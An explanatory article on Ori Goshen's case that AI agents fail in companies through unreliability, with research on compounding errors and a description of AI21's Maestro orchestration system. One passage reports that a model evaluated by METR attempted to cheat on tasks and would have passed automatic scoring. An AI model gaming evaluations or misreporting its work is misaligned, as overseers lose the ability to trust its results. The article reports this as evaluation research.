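# Ori Goshen on why AI agents fail in companies, and AI21's Maestro system

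## Ori Goshen, AI21 and the case that unreliability keeps agents out of company work

Ori Goshen is an Israeli software entrepreneur and co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, a Tel Aviv company that develops artificial intelligence for large organisations. He served in the Israeli army's Intelligence Corps, joined the internet-calling start-up Fring in 2007 and later ran an analytics company. *Founder Story* (2025), an interview published by Pitango, an AI21 investor, covers his childhood and this career. Goshen founded AI21 in 2017 with Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist and emeritus professor at Stanford, and Amnon Shashua, the founder of the driver-assistance firm Mobileye. The company began with a writing assistant called Wordtune. It then built language models for businesses, starting with the Jurassic series in 2021 and followed by Jamba in March 2024. In March 2025 it launched Maestro, a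 system that plans the work of language models and checks the results, according to Contrary Research's company profile, *AI21 Labs*.

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that produces its output by predicting what comes next, so the same request can give different answers. An agent is a system in which an LLM carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as search, databases or code. In *From hype to maturity*, a February 2025 essay written after the World Economic Forum in Davos, Goshen observed that many products sold as agents were improved automation tools, and that marketing often shaped the definition more than engineering did. The older way to use a model for multi-step work is a hard-coded chain, a workflow whose steps a programmer fixes in advance and which calls a model only at set points.

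Goshen argues that companies keep agents out of important work because the agents are unreliable, and that the remedy is a layer of planning and checking software around the model.

### The diagnosis in 2024

Goshen set out the problem on 26 September 2024 at a conference held by the Israeli business daily Calcalist. According to *Not just another scaled-up model*, the report of the talk in Calcalist's English edition, CTech, he gave four reasons why so few organisations had put generative AI to work. The first was reliability, because models invent facts and fail at elementary operations such as multiplication while presenting the wrong result as correct. The second was transparency, since people in industries where errors are expensive expect an explanation with an answer. The third was the high cost of running the models, and the fourth was data security, because companies hesitate to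 send contracts and trade secrets to another company's cloud.

In late 2024, Goshen told the technology news site VentureBeat that agents were not yet in production mainly because they were unreliable. He said the models are stochastic, meaning that chance plays a part in every output, so engineers would have to add other components to reach the reliability that companies need. He also warned buyers that "charismatic demos are easy to do" and that the industry was closer to the demo than to the product. A demo only has to work once, on a case the presenter chose, so it doesn't show that an agent can handle the cases a business process meets every day. At the time, Goshen advised that companies could use the technology for research but not yet to inform decisions.

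Goshen gave a clearer account of those other components in *A future beyond models*, an essay published in Calcalist on 4 December 2024 that made the case for compound AI systems. A compound system combines several language models, each suited to one aspect of the task; external tools such as search engines and databases; and control logic, which is ordinary software that oversees the order of steps, checks results or picks a strategy. The simplest widely used example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program first fetches relevant documents and the model then answers from them instead of from memory. Goshen claimed that compound systems handle problems of several steps more dependably and give the organisation more control, not that they are smarter than the models inside them.

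He acknowledged that the parts of a compound system need close coordination, that privacy and model stability remain difficult, and that too few people know how to design and maintain such systems. He also thought that some of the disappointment came from unrealistic expectations, since nobody should count on flawless long documents or perfect code from a first draft. The shortage of skilled builders matters most for what came next, because a company convinced by the case for compound systems still has to find someone to build them.

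### Prompt and pray, or a hard-coded chain

AI21 calls the careless alternative "prompt and pray", which means giving a model an open-ended instruction and letting it decide every step. Shoham (2025) used the phrase in *AI 'prompt and pray' hasn't cut it in the enterprise*, a February 2025 essay for Fortune, and Goshen repeated it the next month in an interview with theCUBE, a technology video channel. Goshen said AI21 kept seeing developers go through the same sequence. They begin by putting a model in charge of the whole process: "You prompt the system and you hope for the best." The demo goes well, further use shows that the system is brittle, and the developers fall back on the hard-coded chain, which he calls static chaining.

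In a chain, the developer, rather than the model, decides how to retrieve information, which of the company's internal services to call, which model to use at each point and how to word each prompt. This brings back control but ties the system to one use. In a 2025 talk at the RAISE Summit, a technology conference, Goshen complained that such chains are rigid and slow to build. He made the same point at the AI Dev 25 conference in New York, where, according to Summify's *Ori Goshen*, a machine-made summary of the talk, he presented the choice as one between automation and accuracy.

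On theCUBE, Goshen gave the example of a financial institution that has to produce hundreds of detailed reports a day, in which mistakes are costly. If a model runs the whole job, it may consult the right filings for one report and skip them for the next, and the institution cannot rule this out beforehand. A programmer could fix the steps instead, but then every report would go through the same ones, even when a company's accounts call for a step the programmer didn't anticipate.

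Goshen proposes combining the two. In *From hype to maturity* he called this hybrid orchestration, in which software plans the steps afresh for each task while people oversee the process and can adjust it. He described it to theCUBE as a new contract between developers and AI. The developer states the task and the requirements the result must meet. An orchestration layer, which is software outside the model, is responsible for meeting those requirements and decides which steps, models and tools to use.

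The choice companies face is somewhat less stark in practice. Shoham wrote in the Fortune essay that companies never use language models as stand-alone solutions and already embed them in larger systems, which people put together by hand. If so, few firms in early 2025 were trusting important work to a model alone. Most had chosen the chain, or something like it, and the open question was whether software could assemble these systems better and more cheaply than their own engineers. The claim that it can is narrower than the slogan but more useful, because it can be tested by comparing an automatically planned system with a competently hand-built one.

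### What Goshen means by risk

By 2025 Goshen had narrowed his claim that generative AI is unfit for companies. According to Summify, he accepted in his AI Dev 25 talk that existing tools do well at data entry and marketing copy. His concern was valuable work in which errors are expensive, such as financial underwriting (deciding whether to take on a loan or an insurance risk, and at what price) and compliance review (checking that a company's documents and conduct meet the rules). Such work also tends to take many steps, and early errors carry through to the end.

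This is why an accuracy score can sound high and still be useless. Goshen told theCUBE that 85% accuracy is not good enough for some uses. At that rate, 45 out of 300 daily financial reports would be wrong. Since nobody would know which 45, somebody would have to check all 300, and most of the saving would be lost. Shoham set the threshold even higher in *Yoav Shoham*, an interview with the Israeli business newspaper Globes, where he said that a business that is "brilliant 95% of the time" and talks nonsense the rest of the time is dead.

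The danger Goshen has in mind is a bad loan or a breach of the rules that nobody caught, not an AI system that escapes human control. In the same Globes interview, Shoham treated doomsday predictions as dubious and unreliability as the thing to worry about. At AI Dev 25, Goshen contrasted the pursuit of superintelligence with a more modest aim, "organizational intelligence", meaning systems that understand how work gets done in a particular organisation and improve it. Goshen's argument concerns mistakes agents make because they lack competence, and leaves aside whether a very capable agent might do the wrong thing on purpose.

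Goshen has said little about regulation and ethics. In *From hype to maturity*, he predicted that regulations arriving in 2025 would shape the market, and he called for responsible governance that does not stifle progress. He said the West stresses transparency and ethical AI, while the East puts technological dominance and state control first. He also reported that some people at Davos feared wider economic disparities and threats to privacy, while others saw AI as merely a tool. He proposed no particular rule, and his one concrete safeguard is the human oversight he wants built into orchestration.

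AI21 sells the kind of remedy Goshen says the problem needs, and the remedies he stresses have changed with its products. In the September 2024 talk, a few weeks after the release of Jamba 1.5, they included a new model architecture that he said produced fewer hallucinations. Six months later, with Maestro announced, the emphasis was on orchestration. The underlying belief predates both products. Goshen told Pitango that the founders started in 2017 from the idea that deep learning is good at recognising patterns but needs rule-based logic beside it to reason. AI21's commercial interest is therefore a reason to ask for outside evidence that the remedy works, but a weaker reason to doubt that the problem exists.

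### How many companies use generative AI in production

Both founders base the case on one number, 6%, from a study sponsored by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Goshen cited it in September 2024 as the share of organisations with generative AI in production. The number dates from the summer of 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, though it has since been treated as a 2024 figure. That summer, Davenport, Bean and Wang surveyed 334 chief data officers and holders of similar posts for *CDO Agenda 2024*, whose title refers to the year ahead. Nearly a third of respondents said their employees were experimenting with generative AI individually, 16% said their organisations had banned employees from using it, and 6% had at least one application in production.

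The 6% figure has been used for three different quantities. Davenport and colleagues counted companies, but Shoham gave it as the share of generative AI projects that reach production. Goshen did the same on theCUBE, citing reports of "five, 6%" of projects. *From hype to maturity* gives it as the share of companies that had fully integrated AI into their operations. A company with one working chatbot and fifty abandoned trials would be in Davenport and colleagues' 6%, yet only about 2% of its projects succeeded, and it has not fully integrated AI into its operations.

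The survey also offers little evidence for or against Goshen's explanation of the figure. When Davenport and colleagues asked about the biggest challenges, 46% of the data officers pointed to data quality and to finding the right use cases, 43% to guardrails for responsible use, and 42% to security and privacy. But the list of answers had no entry for the accuracy or consistency of the models themselves, so an executive worried about wrong answers would have had to tick "guardrails" or "other".

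Two years later, AWS (2025) reported that 44% of organisations had moved generative AI into production. The average organisation had run 45 experiments in 2024 and expected about 20 to reach users by 2025. VentureBeat's *Generative AI overtakes security in global tech budgets for 2025* lists the nine countries covered, including the United States, Germany, India and Japan. The two surveys reached different groups, so the difference between 6% and 44% is only a rough measure of growth, and AWS has an interest in reporting that customers are moving ahead. Even so, the change is too large for differences in method alone to explain.

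On theCUBE, Goshen said that the low figures did not merely reflect a learning curve, and that something fundamental about the technology held companies back. But adoption rose this fast largely before orchestration products such as Maestro reached the market, which is what a learning curve would look like. Goshen could reasonably reply that the surveys count easy uses along with hard ones. In May 2025 he said in Amplify Partners' *How AI21 Labs Builds Frontier Models For The Enterprise* (2025) that a typical large company might have tens of uses in production and thousands waiting. If the waiting ones are the underwriting and compliance jobs, the total could rise while those jobs stay out of production. The 44% covers generative AI of every kind, so it is only an upper limit on the share of those organisations that had agents in production in 2025, and it doesn't measure how much of the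 valuable work those agents did.

### AI21 since the restructuring of 2026

AI21 struggled while Goshen was making this case. CTech's *AI21 Labs*, an index of its coverage of the company, records a $300 million funding round that the press reported in May 2025 but that never closed, followed by talks about a sale to the chipmaker Nvidia for $2–3 billion. After those talks failed, it records talks with the cloud company Nebius in April 2026. On 18 May 2026 AI21 announced that it would lay off 110 of its 180 employees, stop selling language models and put all its resources into Maestro. In a statement printed in Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*, the company said that models alone were not a sufficient source of income. The acquisition talks with Nebius had also ended, and CTech's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* reported that the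 two companies had signed a commercial partnership instead.

AI21 also announced contracts worth tens of millions of dollars with large customers for Maestro, including Nebius, and partnerships with companies such as the website builder Wix. It is unclear how much demand for Maestro these deals represent. CTech's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* cited sources who said that Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for AI21's team and that many of the engineers would move there. AI21 denied that it had been sold and described the deal as an agreement to build Maestro into Nebius's cloud services. If the sources are right, part of the money was for the team rather than for Maestro. The same article cited industry estimates that AI21's annual revenue had been below $50 million for several years, and blamed both the company's pursuit of too many lines of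 business and the cost of competing with much larger firms. None of this counts against Goshen's diagnosis, because a company can be right about what its customers need and still fail to sell it to them.

The company had also begun to describe reliability as one of several problems, rather than the only one, as it had in 2024. Through 2025 Goshen spoke of agents that never reached production. The May 2026 statement describes organisations struggling to implement and optimise agents they have already built, and to balance quality, cost and response time while keeping them reliable. AI Engineer's *Stop Chunking Like It's 2022* (2026), a conference page for a talk by an AI21 employee, also presents Maestro as a tool for tuning agents and for routing calls among models to balance cost against quality.

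In July 2026 CTech's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* reported that Shashua intended to leave both the company and its board. Goshen and Shoham stayed on as joint chief executives. On 5 November they gave an interview to Globes. Introducing it in *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה* ("We went through five stages of grief in an hour"), Assaf Gilad (2026) wrote that the company had changed its business focus four times since it began. The two founders talked about their mistakes, what they regard as a healthy parting from Shashua, and a new product backed by Nvidia.

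## Whether errors compound, and whether better models remove the problem

Goshen says agents do well in demos but fail at longer work because small errors compound. According to Plushcap's *AI all the work*, a third-party summary of AI21's post about his RAISE Summit keynote, he said that language models perform single tasks with about 90% accuracy but struggle when a process involves many tasks in sequence.

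If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole process succeeds with probability p^n. At 90% per step, an agent completes 59% of five-step processes, 35% of ten-step processes and 12% of twenty-step processes. To complete 95% of ten-step processes, it would have to succeed at about 99.5% of steps, making one error in 200 instead of one in ten.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps an agent can take before its success rate falls to a chosen level s. The number is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the agent's accuracy per step. For a success rate of 50%, an agent with 90% accuracy per step manages about 7 steps, one with 99% manages 69, and one with 99.9% manages 693. So although the formula makes a 90% agent look hopeless, it also implies that small gains in accuracy are very valuable. Those gains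 could come from Goshen's remedy or from a better model, so the formula doesn't favour his remedy over a better model.

The formula also assumes that every error ruins the result. It therefore leaves out how often agents recover, which matters as much as how often they err. An agent that searches the wrong database and then the right one, for example, has lost only time. If an agent errs on 10% of steps, but nine in ten of those errors are harmless or the agent repairs them, its effective accuracy is 99% per step, and it completes 82% of twenty-step processes instead of 12%.

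### What happens on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors compound on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

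The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that some histories were fully correct and others contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. This is likely because language models learn to continue text in the way it began, so they follow mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models handled long histories better but still showed this effect. For these models, the steps were not independent, which made long tasks harder than p^n predicts.

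In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found a similar decline across long runs, with accuracy per step falling from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. In one test, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Seven of nine models succeeded every time when the chain had two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had sixteen. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which were small or old by 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how far a current agent gets.

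Evidence on more realistic work comes mainly from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on software tasks and recorded how often agents completed the same ones. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it completes in half of its attempts. This horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, and the study had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

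Companies care about those higher levels, and estimates of them depend heavily on the curve fitted to the data. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. This is p^n with minutes in place of steps, and it fits METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes.

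Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). An analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that the risk of failure per minute falls as a task proceeds. For a given 50% horizon, agents would then do better on very long tasks, but worse on short ones, than a constant rate predicts. With Hamilton's typical value for agents, the 99% horizon falls from nine minutes to about half a minute. METR's curve, which fits slightly better, gives a horizon about twenty times longer than Hamilton's. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

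Even the falling risk may only be a result of averaging easy tasks with hard ones. If an agent has 99% accuracy per step on half of its tasks and 80% on the other half, it completes 51% of all tasks at ten steps and 41% at twenty. The second ten steps look much safer because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though the risk per step is constant within each task. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's cannot distinguish this case from a real fall in risk, but that repeated runs of the same task can help to do so. For five frontier models in METR's older data, the repeated runs were evidence against a constant or falling risk, assuming that runs of the same task are independent. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

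The repeated runs also bear on Goshen's complaint that models are stochastic. If chance decided each run separately, about 60% of METR's sets of repeated runs would have ended all in success or all in failure. The actual share, which Zhao takes from earlier work by Nguyen and Fithian, is 83%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of an agent's unreliability therefore comes from differences between tasks rather than from chance. A company can learn a good deal by testing an agent on a recurring task, but running a failing agent again will often produce another failure.

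### The case for waiting for better models

A reader could accept everything above and still doubt that companies need an orchestration layer, because better models may solve the problem. Much of the evidence for this view comes from Sinha and colleagues. They found that Qwen3 models stopped copying their past mistakes when "thinking" was switched on, which makes a model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-V3 without thinking could chain only a handful of additions in one answer, while its thinking version, R1, managed more than 100. At an 80% accuracy threshold, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies about 99.99% accuracy per step, far above the 90% in Goshen's talk.

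Simple techniques applied from outside the model helped less in the same experiments. Telling models to verify their own answers did not fully stop earlier errors from causing later ones, and taking a majority vote over several attempts only slightly increased the length of task they could complete. The adding task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues call success on it necessary but not sufficient for real work. But METR's results on software tasks point the same way. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

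In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argued against scaffolding, the tools and control software that engineers build around a model. They tested models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by having them read the code directly instead of searching it step by step. When the code was too long, they first used a model to rank the files and dropped the least relevant. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 38% of the problems this way, compared with 32% with carefully tuned scaffolding. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 50.8% with the same method.

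Jiang and colleagues note that errors also compound in a pipeline of many stages, so each component an engineer adds can reduce accuracy as well as improve it. They also point to image recognition and machine translation, where single neural networks replaced elaborate pipelines. Their method still cost more than an agentic system and scored lower than the strongest ones. It also kept one part of the scaffolding, in which software used tests and a majority vote to choose among eight candidate repairs the model wrote for each problem. Without that validation, the Gemini 1.5 Pro system solved 32% of the problems. The experiment is good evidence that a stronger model can do without elaborate searching, but much weaker evidence that it can do without checks. The method also doesn't carry over easily to a company whose information is spread across many systems that no model can read at once.

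Among developers of frontier agents, OpenAI has come close to this position. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, reported that the agents its researchers used were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. It also said OpenAI's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That supports the premise that models are learning to do long work. OpenAI did not conclude that outside scaffolding loses its value, and it said that people still judge which results to pursue.

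In November, OpenAI published a second report, on its agents' uneven performance. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's internal figures with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. For 80% success, Naam put the benchmark-based frontier on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own work. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark figure is an estimate and some requests inside a company may be impossible to fulfil. But a gap this large is a reason not to assume that agents with a long horizon on tidy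 tasks will do as well on office work.

METR's most recent results are uneven in the same way. The title of its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), sums up the general direction. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the gains were weaker where the work called for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Underwriting and compliance review involve both verifiable work and judgment, since software can check a sum but not always whether a risk is acceptable.

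### Knowing which result to trust

Even with a higher average success rate, a company does not know which individual results are wrong. At 99% accuracy, only three of the 300 daily reports in the earlier example would be faulty, but the company would still have to check every report to find them.

If a check catches every error, checking an agent's work is worthwhile when the chance of an error times the loss it causes exceeds the cost of the check. At 85% accuracy, an error has to cost more than about seven times as much as a check. At 99% it has to cost more than 100 times as much, and at 99.9% more than 1,000 times. Better models therefore remove the need for checking in a growing share of work, including many routine reports. The need lasts longest in the kind of work Goshen has in mind, such as lending, where a single bad loan can cost thousands of times as much as an hour of review.

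Supporters of better models can answer that the model will check its own work. Thinking models have learned to correct their own mistakes, which raises their average performance. But a company also needs to know when an agent has done something other than what it was asked, and the agent's own report is poor evidence of that. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted its attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The model was very capable, and automatic scoring alone would have accepted work that reviewers rejected. This favours a check that the agent does not control, although the model's developer could supply one just as well as AI21.

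### The transformer as a bottleneck

In his 2024 interview with VentureBeat, Goshen also blamed the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer uses attention, which compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the tokens before it, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Goshen argued that agents make this worse because they call a model many times, often with a long context at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record of the work, the record holds 40,000 tokens after twenty steps. Unless the software saves the results of earlier computation, the model will have processed 420,000 tokens by then, because it goes through the whole record again at every step.

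Mamba, a design by researchers at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, avoids most of those comparisons. It keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But the summary can lose details that attention could have looked up. AI21's Jamba, short for "Joint Attention and Mamba", consists mostly of Mamba layers with attention layers in between. This combination avoids much of the extra computation and still lets the model refer back to the exact text.

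Goshen's argument is sound as a claim about cost. VentureBeat went further and reported that he attributed the shortage of agents in production to the reliance on transformers. But the main reason he gave in his own words was that stochastic models are unreliable, and transformers are not the only models that involve randomness. A language model of either design, including Jamba, assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A cheaper design can improve reliability indirectly, by making extra attempts and checks affordable.

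There is a little evidence that design affects long tasks more directly. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, which combines attention with an alternative that needs less compute, outperformed larger models that use attention alone. This is only one model, and its training may explain part of the difference. But Mittal found that the number of steps drove the decline rather than the length of the context, and that shortening the history made the decline steeper. If so, much of the problem would remain even if models could handle long contexts with less compute.

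The "T" in GPT stands for "transformer", and GPT-5 did best in the adding test, so the transformer design did not prevent long, accurate work in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the design of their strongest agents of 2026, which may or may not be hybrids like Jamba. AI21 no longer needs the answer for its own business, because it has stopped selling language models and RAISE Summit describes Maestro as "model-agnostic", meaning that it can run on models of any design.

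## How Maestro plans, runs and checks a task

AI21 Labs' *Walkthrough Guide* introduces Maestro with a small programming task, writing a Python function that calculates Fibonacci numbers (the series 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, in which each number is the sum of the two before it). The function must be under ten lines, use descriptive variable names and include a proper docstring, the note inside a function that explains what it does. The guide first shows the ordinary approach, which is to put the task and all these conditions into one prompt. AI21 says a model often misses one of the conditions, and the developer can't see which one without reading the code.

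### What the developer supplies

AI21 Labs' *Quick Start* shows a similar request written as a call to Maestro. The instruction is a single sentence asking for the function, and the conditions go in a separate list of requirements, each with a name and a plain-English description. One requirement limits the function to ten lines, and the other asks for a docstring in Google's format. The developer also sets a budget, here "low", and asks for a report on the requirements.

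AI21 Labs' reference page for this call, *Create run*, lists the other options. A developer can state up to ten requirements of up to 128 words each. If the output doesn't fully meet a requirement the developer marked as mandatory, the overall score drops to zero. The developer can also list tools that Maestro may use, such as web search, a search of uploaded files or the company's own services. They can name one model for the run or let Maestro choose.

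The budget has three levels. At "low", Maestro takes a single execution step; at "medium", it takes several; at "high", it tries several strategies, each with several steps. AI21 Labs estimates that these levels take about 20, 60 and 100 seconds, respectively. According to Summify, Goshen described finer limits in his AI Dev 25 talk, set in tokens, cost per query or response time, but the documented call offers only the three levels. The documentation for it does not say how many model calls each level allows.

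### The plan

Summify reports that Maestro identifies which steps in a task depend on others and puts checkpoints between steps. One of the financial reports in Goshen's example needs this kind of planning far more than a Fibonacci function, which needs hardly any. Software could fetch a company's filings and share prices at the same time, because neither step depends on the other. It would need both to calculate ratios, and would write the text only after that. A checkpoint after the first step could confirm that the filings cover the right year, so that a mistake there wouldn't affect later steps.

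In a 2025 conference talk, written up in AI Engineer's *Real AI Agents Need Planning, Not Just Prompting*, Yuval Belfer of AI21 explained how Maestro divides work between a planner and an execution engine. The planner chooses how to proceed, and the engine runs the plan, including any steps that can run in parallel. The engine also estimates the cost, response time and chance of success of each possible route, and the planner uses those estimates to choose. Routes can differ in how the system retrieves documents, which model it calls and how it sets that model's parameters.

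Belfer contrasted this with ReAct, a common design in which an agent reasons about its situation, takes one action, looks at the result and repeats. A ReAct agent leaves a record of what it did, but not necessarily of why it chose that route over another. A planner that ranks alternatives could also record the ones it rejected. AI21 Labs made the related argument that thinking models' reasoning is inefficient and hard to control. It prefers to search over sequences of actions.

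Goshen called Maestro's plans deterministic, but the models that carry out the steps are still stochastic, so the word can only apply to the plan. Belfer advised starting with the simplest system that works and adding a planner only when a task needs one.

The budget determines how many alternatives Maestro tries. Suppose the engine estimates that three ways of finding a filing have 80%, 70% and 50% chances of success, and the budget allows two of them. If their failures are independent, running the best two gives a 94% chance that at least one succeeds. But the extra attempt is useful only if Maestro can identify the correct result. For written answers, Belfer described a similar method, best-of-N, in which the system generates several candidates from one or more models, discards the unpromising ones and uses the rest of the budget to improve the best. A final "reduce" step selects one result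 or combines several.

AI21 has disclosed little about how the planner works. Its public descriptions do not explain how the engine estimates a probability of success, what data it uses or how accurate the estimates are. A planner with poor estimates would spend its budget on the wrong routes, and a customer would have no simple way to notice. In *You Can’t Have an Agent Without a Plan* (2025), an episode of AI21's podcast YAAP, Nitzan Cohen, a technical lead at the company, discussed training planners by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good outcomes. AI21 has not documented whether it trained Maestro's planner that way.

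### Validators and fixers

Once Maestro has a draft, it enters a loop that AI21 Labs calls "Generate → Validate → Fix". Validators score the draft from 0.0 to 1.0 on each requirement. A fixer then revises the draft to address any score below 1.0, and the validators score it again. The loop stops when the draft meets every requirement or the budget runs out. For example, if the first Fibonacci function had a good docstring but ran to thirteen lines, only the length requirement would fail, so the fixer would shorten the function.

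A validator can check some requirements by running ordinary code. A few lines of Python can count the lines in a function or the words in a report and give the same answer every time. Code can also run the output, for instance to test whether the Fibonacci function returns 55 for the tenth number. Other requirements, such as a formal tone or a clear docstring, depend on meaning, so Maestro uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output. The judge is a stochastic model too and can be wrong, even about things code can check easily, such as a word count.

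According to Summify, Goshen said that Maestro uses specialised judges, each checking a single constraint. Maestro is meant to solve the problem of models overlooking conditions as they write, and a model judging five conditions at once could overlook one too. A judge with a single question is less likely to let a strong answer on one condition hide a failure on another, and its verdict identifies exactly what the fixer needs to change. Goshen accepted that such judgments remain probabilistic, but said that narrowing them improves reliability in practice. This approach requires more model calls, since a draft with five such requirements needs five judgments, repeated after every repair.

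Goshen also said that customers can supply their own code-based validators. But in the public reference, a requirement has only a name, a description and the mandatory setting, with no field for a test. AI21 does not explain in the reference how Maestro chooses between code and a judge to check a requirement, so a developer who writes "no more than ten lines" cannot be sure which will count the lines.

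### What a passed check means

Maestro returns the output with an execution trace, which records its calls to models and tools, and the requirements report. In AI21 Labs' sample, a smartphone review run on a low budget scores 1.0 for its word count and 1.0 for listing pros and cons, but 0.6 for its rating, because the model wrote "4 out of 5" where the developer had asked for stars. The report shows that Maestro stopped because the budget was exhausted, and lists an overall score of 0.67. AI21 does not state how it calculates this score, but it is probably the share of requirements that the review met in full, since the average of the three scores would be 0.87.

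This makes the result verifiable in a limited sense. A person can inspect what Maestro did and how the output scored on the written requirements, but neither record proves that the output is correct. In the Fibonacci example, a function that returned the wrong numbers could meet both requirements, since neither covers whether the numbers are right.

The requirements can even make the code worse. A Google-style docstring that lists the function's input and output takes about eight lines, and the line that names the function takes another, which leaves one line for the calculation. A fixer could fit the calculation on that line by making the function call itself twice, once for each of the two preceding numbers. The answers would be right and both scores could be 1.0, but the function would need about 40 billion calls to compute the fiftieth number, compared with fifty short steps in a longer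 version.

One of AI21's own examples has a similar weakness. In it, Maestro answers a question about an air conditioner that won't start because its compressor is still preheating. One mandatory requirement is to flag actions that only qualified technicians may take. According to the printed answer, bypassing the preheating is not safe, and only qualified technicians should attempt it. The answer meets the requirement, but a technician who reads it still doesn't know whether the bypass is allowed.

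Globes' *AI21 launches Maestro planning and orchestration system* reported that Goshen said at the launch that the system would give an answer along with its level of reliability. A requirement score doesn't measure that reliability, because a review that scores 0.6 for lacking a star rating doesn't necessarily have a 60% chance of being right. AI21 Labs' product page, *AI21 Maestro*, also advertises confidence scores, but doesn't explain how Maestro calculates them or how often answers with a given score are correct.

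In its guidance on writing requirements, AI21 tells developers to avoid conditions that are vague, such as "make it good", or that nobody can measure. For example, a bank can easily require that a loan assessment cite the applicant's last three annual accounts, but it can't easily require that the loan be a sensible risk.

### What checking can do for a ten-step task

Even imperfect checks can greatly improve the odds of completing a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success (Goshen's figure for single tasks), and the system retries a step once if a check rejects the result. If the check catches a share c of errors and a retry succeeds with probability r, each step's chance of success rises from p to p + (1 − p) × c × r. A check that catches 70% of errors therefore raises it from 90% to 96.3% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9). The first three rows of the table assume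 that retries are independent of the first attempt and that the check never rejects a correct result. The last two rows each relax one of these assumptions.

| Check, with one retry per step | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 90% | 35% |
| Catches every error | 99% | 90% |
| Catches 70% of errors | 96.3% | 69% |
| Catches 70% of errors, but a retry works only half the time | 93.5% | 51% |
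| Catches 70% of errors, but also rejects 10% of correct results | 95.4% | 62% |

The assumption about retries is the more doubtful of the two, because METR found that agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. A fixer has some advantage over a blind retry because it is given a specific fault to correct. Trying a different model or search may also help, which supports Maestro's practice of exploring several routes.

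More retries would not make up for a weak check. With the check that catches 70% of errors, unlimited retries would raise success over ten steps only from 69% to 72%, because the errors it misses never trigger a retry. To do better, a company has to improve the validators, and a larger budget helps only if Maestro uses it for better checks.

The check also determines how many failures go unnoticed. With a perfect check, Maestro could detect and report every failure that remained after the retry. With the 70% check, even if Maestro also checks each retry, about 27% of ten-step runs would end in a wrong result with no warning, compared with 65% if there were no checks.

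### From checking outputs to choosing configurations

In March 2025, AI21 presented Maestro mainly as a way to make outputs more accurate. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI21 debuts Maestro AI planning and orchestration system* (2025), the system split a task into smaller steps, simulated several approaches, picked the one most likely to give a correct answer and checked the result for errors. Users could already set a limit on cost. In the product AI21 released that July, developers could not combine requirement checks with file search or web search until 18 September 2025, according to AI21 Labs' changelog. Most of the financial and legal work in AI21's marketing depends on document search.

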